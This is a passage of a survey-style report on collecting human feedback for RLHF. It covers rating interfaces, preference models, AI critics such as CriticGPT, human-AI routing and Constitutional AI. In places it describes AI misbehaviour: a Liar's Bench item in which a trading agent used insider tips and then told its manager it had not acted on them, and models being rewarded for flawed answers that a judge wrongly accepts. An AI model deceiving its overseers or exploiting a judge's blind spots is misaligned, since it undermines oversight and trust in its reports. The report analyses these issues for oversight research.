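Whoever the raters are, their answers depend on what developers show them and ask them. The white lines in the robot-hand video, for example, changed what the robot learned. The rating screen is therefore part of the training method, but alignment researchers often treat it as an implementation detail, as Shi (2026) complains in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. Shi divides the path from a model's output to a label into five stages:

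| Stage | What developers decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which outputs the rater sees | Four answers that reflect different values |
| Visual transformation | How the outputs look | A long answer split into separate claims |
| Display | What the rater can bring up on screen | A button that switches between the claims and the full text |
| Interaction | What the rater can do before answering | Browsing video clips and choosing which to compare |
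| Feedback | What kind of answer the rater gives | A choice, ranking, score or correction |

The InstructGPT screen differed from an ordinary side-by-side comparison only in the sampling stage (more than two outputs at once) and the feedback stage (a ranking instead of a choice). The stages help identify what a design leaves unchanged, but Shi doesn't measure which of them matters most, and Shi helped create both designs that the paper analyses in detail. The scheme also has no obvious place for the wording of the question or the raters' training, both of which can change the labels.

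### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the display of long answers. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence saying that someone acts, has written and directed two short films, and is developing a feature becomes four claims, one for each activity. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the less relevant claims appear in lighter grey. Lines labelled with keywords connect similar claims in the two answers. Raters can return to the full text at any time. Unlike the AI assistants in the next section, the AI here rearranges the answers and leaves the judgement to the rater.

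The researchers tested DxHF with 160 people recruited through Prolific, using ten pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Each person chose the more helpful answer in five pairs with DxHF and in five with an ordinary screen. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, so each additional match required about six minutes of extra work.

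The extra 18 seconds are a reasonable use of time. A majority vote of three independent raters who are each right 61.6% of the time would be right 67% of the time, which is about the same gain. But the two additional judgements would take more than 18 seconds, since the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds per response.

The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who gave the highest certainty rating. The remaining "less certain" group included 138 of the 160 participants.

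Shi and colleagues call these matches accuracy, but their "ground truth" consists of choices that earlier crowdworkers made. Suppose the earlier workers chose the worse answer in two of the ten pairs because it sounded more confident. A screen that helped raters catch every error would then score 80%, while one that led them to repeat the earlier mistakes would score 100%. Shi and colleagues observe that DxHF moved people's answers towards the consensus. Reading claims one at a time may well help people notice false ones, but researchers would need answers with verified errors to show this.

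The ten pairs were also unusual, because Shi and colleagues had removed short answers, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and topics that required specialist knowledge. Recruiting more participants would not show whether the result holds for other kinds of answers.

Another test with 36 people compared the full interface with one that lacked the connecting lines and one that lacked the grey shading. Each version received 108 judgements, and the reported percentages correspond to 72 matches for the full version, 71 without the lines and 68 without the shading. Participants rated the full version most useful, but the differences in matches are too small to show which feature improves their choices.

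The researchers say DxHF does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, because these are qualities of the whole text. One participant warned that raters might analyse the claims without forming an overall impression of the answer. The relevance scores could also introduce bias. For example, if a user asks only about the dose of a medicine, the model might fade a warning about dangerous interactions.

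### Comparing groups of outputs

With DxHF, raters spend more time on each judgement to improve it. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead tried to collect more labels per minute of rater time. Their interface arranges short clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The rater browses the chart, selects two groups of clips and says which group is better. If the groups contain six and eight clips, the software records eight preference pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers recorded all 48 possible pairs instead, the policy often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

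Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work taught a hopping robot to move to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. The group interface yielded 86.7% more preference pairs than ordinary comparison, with a slightly lower error rate (10.8% compared with 12.8%). However, one group judgement produces several pairs, so people did not necessarily make more judgements, and pairs from the same judgement partly repeat the same information. Robots trained with the group interface scored 61% higher on average, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

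The larger improvement of 69.34% reported in the paper's abstract comes from simulated raters. In the successful condition, the simulated rater used the clips' true scores, which no human rater has, to choose which groups to compare. When the software chose the groups and every method received the same number of pairs, group comparison did worse than ordinary comparison. Much of its benefit therefore seems to depend on people choosing informative comparisons, and the ten-person study is too small to show how well they do this.

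Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their design would scale to language models. People can take in several short clips quickly, but not eight long answers. For text, ranking is a more modest way to get several comparisons from one judgement. According to Shi, InstructGPT's developers kept all the comparisons from one prompt together during training because they were so closely correlated that treating them separately encouraged overfitting.

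### Teaching raters the algorithm's rule

Developers can also leave the outputs alone and change what they ask about them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this for tasks with many steps. A preference model is an algorithm's assumption about how people turn their goals into choices. The Bradley-Terry model makes the choice depend on a difference in scores, but when raters see only a clip of a longer task, developers still have to decide what the score measures. The researchers considered three possibilities:

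partial return = Σ r

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

change in expected return = Σ r + V(end) − V(start)

Here r is the reward for each step in the clip, and V is the average total reward the agent would get from a given situation if it acted as well as possible from then on. Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a in situation s. Partial return counts only the reward the agent received during the clip. Regret measures how much reward the agent can expect to lose by not making the best decisions available, so lower is better. Change in expected return accounts for both the reward received during the clip and where the agent ends up.

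Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin it collects, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. It can collect each coin only once. In one clip, the van drives three moves towards the destination. In the other, it drives three moves in the opposite direction and collects two coins.

| Clip | Partial return | Best possible final score | Regret |
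|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 45 | 0 |
| Away, with two coins | −1 | 41 | 4 |

A rater who follows partial return chooses the coins 88% of the time, while one who follows regret chooses the direct route 98% of the time. If the algorithm assumes partial return but the rater follows regret, it will wrongly infer that the direct route earned more points.

When nothing depends on chance, as in the van example, the change in expected return is regret with the opposite sign. The two differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it has a regret of 0.90 whether or not it wins, but the change in expected return is 99 for a winning ticket and −1 for a losing one.

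The experiments used a delivery game much like this example. Every participant first learned the scoring rules, so the researchers could calculate which clip each preference model favoured. They then tried four ways of bringing people's choices closer to a chosen model. The table gives the percentage of choices that the model predicted correctly, without the intervention and with it:

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
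|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train raters to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first intervention is only a demonstration, because developers who could calculate these figures would already know the reward they were trying to learn. Training is a practical alternative. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practised on pairs of paths with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs. The researchers also asked them directly which path scored higher under the rule they had learned, so the result combines the effects of the training and the question's wording.

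In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the partial-return question had a statistically significant effect. The regret question had less room to shift people's choices, since their unprompted choices were already closer to regret.

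Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers wrote a question to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret.

Closer agreement with a preference model does not guarantee a better reward function. Training people to follow partial return greatly changed their choices, but the rewards learned from those choices still often produced poor behaviour. The cause seems to have been a shortage of pairs in which one clip ended early and the other continued, and adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind helped.

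All but the first of these experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treated choices by the same person as independent evidence, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. Rewording the question may work differently for raters who haven't been screened this way.

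### Who should adapt to whom

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train people to suit an algorithm, which seems to reverse the purpose of RLHF. They say they aim to change only how people express what they want, not what they want. This is plausible when a question is ambiguous. Someone who prefers one restaurant for its food and another for its prices can answer a question about food without changing their tastes.

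But participants found one rule more natural than the other. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught to prefer the path with the higher score so far gave that rule 4.2. People taught to consider the best possible final score gave theirs 6.3. The first group often recorded choices it did not endorse. This is harmless if the algorithm treats those choices as statements about points earned so far, but harmful if developers later treat them as judgements about which behaviour is better.

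The researchers gave participants their goals through scoring rules, so the experiments can't show whether training leaves people's own goals unchanged. Chatbot raters have no such rules. A company that taught them to count warmth as helpfulness would be changing the goal it trains the model toward, even if it described this as clarifying the question.

It is better to start with a preference model that people already follow fairly well. In every control group in the table, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Regret is harder to compute, but developers could adopt it and use training to address the remaining mismatch. After switching to a different game, people taught regret found it harder to concentrate than people taught partial return, and the researchers suspect fatigue is why the training had no effect.

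The choice matters less for most chatbots, because raters in standard RLHF judge a single response, which largely removes the differences between the models. It matters more for agents and long conversations, where a rater might reward either a good decision or a lucky result.

### Scores, marks and corrections

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. Other forms of feedback carry more but ask more of the rater:

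| Form of feedback | What it adds | What it asks of the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A common scale for all outputs | A consistent standard |
| Marked passage | The location of a fault | Close reading |
| Correction | A better version of the same output | The skill to improve it |
| Demonstration | A complete example of good work | The skill to do the task |
| Description | A judgement about a feature that many outputs share | A generalisation that holds |

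(Users can also explain problems in their own words during a conversation, which a later section covers.)

Scores can be very efficient. If a rater sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, this orders 4,000 pairs, although the rater watched each clip only once. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model on such classes. At each step, the program takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 receive ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Because the method uses only the order of the classes, raters don't need to space them evenly in quality, but the method can't distinguish an excellent top class from one that is merely the least bad.

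Kharyal and colleagues tested the method with eight people, who each did one or two robot tasks and gave 100 ratings per task. The average reported workload was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody made comparisons in this study, so it doesn't show that scoring is easier than comparing. Participants used 4 to 12 rating classes, which caused little trouble because the researchers trained separate reward models for each person. Pooling scores from many raters is harder because some are stricter than others.

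Marking a false passage lets developers penalise it without penalising the rest of the answer. A comparison can lower the score of the whole answer, even if only one of its ten sentences is false. The rater still has to notice the error, and Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Omissions are also hard to mark because there is no passage to highlight.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared scores, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and two kinds of description on ten simulated control tasks. Corrections and demonstrations fit easily into ordinary preference training as preference pairs, with the corrected version preferred to the original and the demonstration preferred to random behaviour. With error-free feedback, descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on a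 swimming task.

No people gave feedback in these experiments. To simulate descriptions, the software grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and assigned each its average true reward. That is far more values than a person could report. The corrections came from expert models that the researchers had already trained. At one minute each, 10,000 human corrections would take about 167 hours. Reward models can learn from all these forms of feedback, but a study without human raters can't show which form makes the best use of a person's time.

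Combining forms of feedback can offset some of their weaknesses. For example, comparisons cancel out a rater's strictness, while scores show when both options are bad. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 framework, notes that developers generally use corrections together with other feedback. But combining forms won't correct a rater's false beliefs, and it takes more work from developers. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for combining feedback, notes that demonstrations generally require a separate interface for each environment.

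Researchers have tested few of these methods thoroughly on people. Kharyal and colleagues report that fewer than half of preference-learning algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. They draw on a survey of 45 studies from 2012 to 2024 in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024). Of the studies that used outside participants, only 41% included non-experts, or at most about nine of the 45. Simulated raters don't get tired or misread questions unless researchers program them to, so most of this work provides little evidence about whether a more demanding form of feedback is worth the effort.

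## Giving raters help from AI

DxHF uses an AI model to rearrange answers, but the raters still have to find the errors. When an answer is too long or too technical for them to check, developers can give an AI model part of the judging as well. They can do this in three ways. Suppose a chatbot has written that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, and somebody must decide whether that is accurate:

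| Arrangement | Who judges | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A rater, with material from an AI model | The rater reads quotations the model found on the vitamin C in strawberries and on how much adults need, then decides |
| Routing | A rater or the AI model, depending on the case | The model is 95% confident in its verdict, so no rater sees the sentence |
| AI feedback | The AI model, following principles that people wrote | The model judges this sentence and all the others |

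### Critiques written by models

OpenAI began by training a model to write critiques for raters, which are short statements of what is wrong with an answer (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

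Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' complaints valid, compared with 73% for the unassisted, so assistance did not lead labellers to accept many more bad ones.

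However, most of the additional complaints were minor, and the task was not very hard. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes per summary and were told to read only as much of the text as necessary, so the critiques may have helped mainly by reducing how much they had to read.

A critic can also help only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues had models write two answers to each question, then picked the better one using either the model's own score for whether an answer was flawed or labellers' judgments of its written critiques. On summaries, the scores picked better answers than the critiques did, and larger models did not close the gap. The models therefore had some information about quality that their critiques did not give the labellers. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques worked better than the scores.

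### CriticGPT

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then compared several critiques of the code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. For example, "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir".

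CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for RLHF. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, they deleted some of the invented bugs, and the edited reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own.

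The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. But the 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of them, it would have exposed serious problems in 6% of all the answers, the same share as the second contractor. The critic can therefore direct attention to answers worth rechecking, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it finds more bad answers than a second rater would.

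McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with AI help, because the comparison would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, but said this might not hold because AI critics may remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones.

### Opportunity and risk

If CriticGPT's reviews are as complete as the human-AI team's, developers might wonder what the raters add. Researchers call it complementarity when human and AI judgements combined are more accurate than either alone. This is possible only if people are right in some cases where the AI is wrong.

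Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities for measuring this. (This is Sander Lanbo Shi, not the Shi who worked on DxHF.) The opportunity is the share of items on which the raters are right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share on which the AI is right and the raters are wrong. If some items go to raters and the AI decides the rest, then

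combined accuracy = AI accuracy + routed opportunity − routed risk

where "routed" means the part of each share that goes to the raters. A perfect chooser would send them all of the opportunity and none of the risk. Its accuracy would exceed that of the better single source by the smaller of the two quantities.

### Routing by confidence

The section on random error covered Jain and colleagues' human ratings of 1,918 chatbot sentences. They also built an AI fact-checker for those sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

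The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the raters, without explaining the difference.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest brought total accuracy to 89.3%.

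The raters corrected about 30 more sentences than they spoiled. They could have corrected at most about 110 of the AI's roughly 235 errors, because the AI made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, and no rater saw those sentences.

Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

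### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help raters on the uncertain sentences, where it was less accurate than they were. One group worked alone, and nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% of the time with none.

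The reason becomes clear when the sentences are divided by whether the AI's hidden or visible verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.) Raters who saw the verdicts gained 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI assistant's judgement when it is wrong, and it happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the information could mislead them. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent it. The quotations helped where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong, presumably because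 a rater can use a good quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The gain from quotations may be due to chance. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group, and the successful one, quotations, had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that small would be roughly one in five.

Another of the nine forms was a short version of debate, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that one side will expose a false step in the other's argument, so that the judge has to check only that step. Jain and colleagues report that earlier experiments helped judges mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a story the judge had not read. In their own version, raters saw one complete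 argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They did not over-rely on either argument, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than raters who worked alone. This was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and the sides could not reply to each other. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in any other group, and some may have ignored it.

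### The effect of practice

In the round with quotations and majority voting described earlier, the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But Jain and colleagues opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters had practice that the unassisted raters in the 89.3% result lacked.

A later round better separates the effects of practice and assistance, because practised raters worked both with and without assistance. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so most of the apparent benefit of the quotations may have come from practice. Showing practised raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

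Routing again beat the AI alone by more than two points. Its benefit is therefore the better supported of the two findings, at least for fact-checking with an AI whose confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy.

### Tests on other tasks

Jain also led two follow-up studies with different teams. One, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), collected questions on specialist knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the raters' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Routing questions by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5-mini alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

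The raters could have corrected the AI on 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), which implies that they would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 28% (the risk), roughly three times as many. The AI's confidence did little to distinguish the two kinds of question, because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones. On the deception questions, using its confidence to distinguish them was no better than guessing.

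Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted raters led by less than one question out of 122. Raters improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though the wrong suggestions did not make raters less accurate on average.

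Shi and colleagues then ran a much larger study of tasks related to AI safety, such as judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, and took the most common answer of three raters for each item. Without assistance, the raters and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well:

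| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. Using the raters' answer whenever they were right and Sonnet was wrong would raise that to 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. The gain would have been about 22 points if the raters' errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, so the raters and Sonnet were often wrong on the same items.

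The 78.0% also overstates what raters know that the AI doesn't, because a perfect chooser's score includes lucky guesses. In one of the datasets, Liar's Bench, the task is to judge whether an AI's message is deceptive. Sonnet was right on 46.6% of the test items, and a perfect chooser between Sonnet and the raters would score 61.5%. But a perfect chooser between Sonnet and a coin toss would score about 73%. Luck is less likely to explain the 10 points that a perfect chooser would gain over Sonnet on FACTS, a set of questions that people answer in their own words after looking things up.

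Real routing methods gained very little. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of raters with a model. For each, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources, raters or model, used alone.

### Assistance that removes useful disagreement

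Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered raters three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But raters became much less likely to be right where the model was wrong:

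| Assistance | Raters right on the model's errors, unassisted | Raters right on the model's errors, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% of all items with Sonnet's candidate answers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this, because raters did better on the items that the models got right.

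In one item from Liar's Bench, a trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider. It mentioned the tips in its report to its manager but said it had not acted on them directly. The dataset labels this "not deceptive" because the report disclosed the tips, and three unassisted raters agreed. Three others saw candidate answers for both sides, including a rationale that the agent had tried to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three answered "deceptive", with less confidence on average than the unassisted raters. A reasonable person might agree with them, since the agent's denial is hard to believe. The case is therefore better evidence that the rationale influenced the raters than that it led them to a wrong answer.

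Splitting the question into sub-questions could also steer raters. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, Gemini wrote and answered the sub-questions, such as which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy. The answers favoured the reply the original user had liked less, and all three assisted raters chose it. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

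### Why the results differ

Both studies found a danger in showing raters an AI's conclusions. Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdicts. The assistance that worked in their study showed raters only evidence, and Shi and colleagues did not test that approach. Shi and colleagues' assistants also could not search the web, though the versions of the models used for comparison could on factual questions. Candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points, and answers from an assistant with search might have lowered it far less.

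The choice of tasks affects how well routing works. Jain and colleagues used sentences from a realistic sample of chatbot answers, most of which the AI judged correctly and confidently. Shi and colleagues wanted room for improvement, so they kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of hidden backdoors in code, for instance, because the model scored 95.8%. Selecting hard tasks leaves more errors for people to correct, but it also removes many of the easy cases in which a confident AI is reliably right.

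The comparison behind the 0.3-point loss was also strict because it used the better source for each dataset, which developers would know only after checking the answers. When Shi and colleagues pooled all the test items and chose whichever source was more consistent, routing between unassisted raters and Sonnet was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. So routing may help a little even here, though far less than the 12 points that perfect routing would add.

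Some of the apparent harm from assistance may come from differences between the groups of raters. Jain and colleagues split one pool of raters into groups to test assistance, but Shi and colleagues collected their conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot tasks, 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people supplied those with subtasks, about 45 each. Practice improves raters, so doing more ratings each could have made the unassisted group look better. The drop in corrections is large and appears with both forms of assistance, so differences between the groups probably don't explain all of it, but measuring how much they explain would require a randomised experiment.

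This evidence suggests that the safest way to collect training data is to ask raters for their own judgements on cases where the AI is unsure, and to give them sources instead of the AI's verdicts. Developers would first have to check, on items with known answers, that the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking raters to commit to an answer before they see any advice, but none of these three studies tried this.

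### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Developers can also remove the rater from individual judgements altogether and have an AI model apply written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model gives instructions. The training then has two stages:

1. The model criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, for example that answers should not help with illegal acts, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
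2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge decides which follows a principle better. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements and continue as in ordinary RLHF.

In the original version, people still compared responses for helpfulness, and the AI judge replaced them only for harmlessness. The general term for training on an AI's judgements is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

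An AI judge can report a probability instead of a bare choice. If it gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the loss for that pair is

loss = −0.8 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.2 · log σ(r_B − r_A)

This loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8, which means a reward gap of 1.39. A large crowd of raters who split 80–20 would produce the same gap, but with AI feedback developers need only one judgement. AI judgements are also far cheaper than human ones, and developers who change a principle can have the AI relabel the whole dataset, whereas human raters would need new instructions, training and pay.

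The same consistency spreads any bias in the judge to all the labels. In the earlier formula for biased ratings, p + fδ, the share f of labels from biased raters is usually below 1, but with a single biased AI judge it is 1. The written principles only partly limit the bias, because the judge still has to decide what a principle means in each case.

### Errors that judge and trainee share

An AI judge is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the model in training. Suppose that model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and that a judge is mistaken about 12% of them:

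| The judge's mistakes | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model's | 24 of 200 | 96 of 800 |
| All on the model's wrong answers | 120 of 200 | 0 of 800 |

Both judges are 88% accurate, about the same as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, but the second approves five times as many wrong answers. Training can make those answers more common, as it does with flaws that human raters miss. Measuring accuracy on other models' answers would not distinguish the two judges.

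Shi and colleagues found some evidence that AI models share errors. On a scale where 1 means two sources are right and wrong on exactly the same items, Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60 with each other, while each scored about 0.41 with the unassisted raters. Part of this difference may be because people make more random errors, which lower the correlation without adding useful knowledge. Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, so a judge and trainee built from the same model would probably overlap more.

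An AI judge can be useful even when it shares its training with the model it judges. Saunders and colleagues had one model write both summaries and critiques of them, and the critiques helped people find flaws in the summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers improved faster. These models had only been trained to imitate human examples, however, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers its judge wrongly accepts.

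People are therefore still needed when an AI model supplies the labels. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker on demonstrations and comparisons by skilled raters, and could measure its accuracy only because three trained people had checked every sentence. They expect such reference answers to become harder to collect as models improve, and say there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning.

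## Learning from users in conversation

An annotator who compares two answers to someone else's question has to guess what that person wanted. The person who asked knows, and often shows it by correcting the answer, rephrasing the request or giving up. A reply such as "make it shorter" also identifies what was wrong, unlike a choice between two answers. But users usually see only one answer, so their reactions don't show what they would have thought of another. Silence is also ambiguous, because a user who leaves may be satisfied or fed up.

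Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
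| Approval | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts with feedback. But the category is broad. One example is a user who asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how that world's social classes see it. That looks more like curiosity than a complaint, so the share of dissatisfied users is probably lower than 26.5%.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

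In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies. The answer was about 9,500 characters long, or roughly 1,500 words, and the user replied "i said 2000 + word". The first of Jin and colleagues' two methods turns such exchanges into training data:

1. A language model recognises the reply as feedback on the answer.
2. The model rewrites its answer to take account of the reply, in this case by making the essay longer. Its prompt says to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.
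3. An existing reward model scores both versions. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, or if other signs suggest that the request was unclear.
4. Each remaining pair contains the original request, the rewrite as the preferred answer and the first answer as the rejected one. The complaint is not part of the request, so the model learns to get the length right the first time.

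The complaints in the experiment did not always fit the answers, because users had been replying to ChatGPT. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. If Llama's essay already had 2,200 words, the complaint about length would be wrong. A company that trained on conversations with its own model would not have this problem.

The second method covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using a profile of the user. A language model writes this profile from the user's earlier messages, in up to five points, such as a liking for statistics. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

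Both methods use the DPO loss from earlier in the report, with the profile p added to the conversation x:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen | x, p)/π_ref(chosen | x, p)) − β · log(π(rejected | x, p)/π_ref(rejected | x, p)) )

The profile matters because users disagree about how long answers should be. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones. The model can learn both preferences with p, whereas without it, pairs from users who favour short answers work against pairs from users who favour long ones. The profile thus gives the model some of the hidden context that distorts ordinary reward models, but only the part that users have revealed in earlier messages.

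### How much the feedback adds

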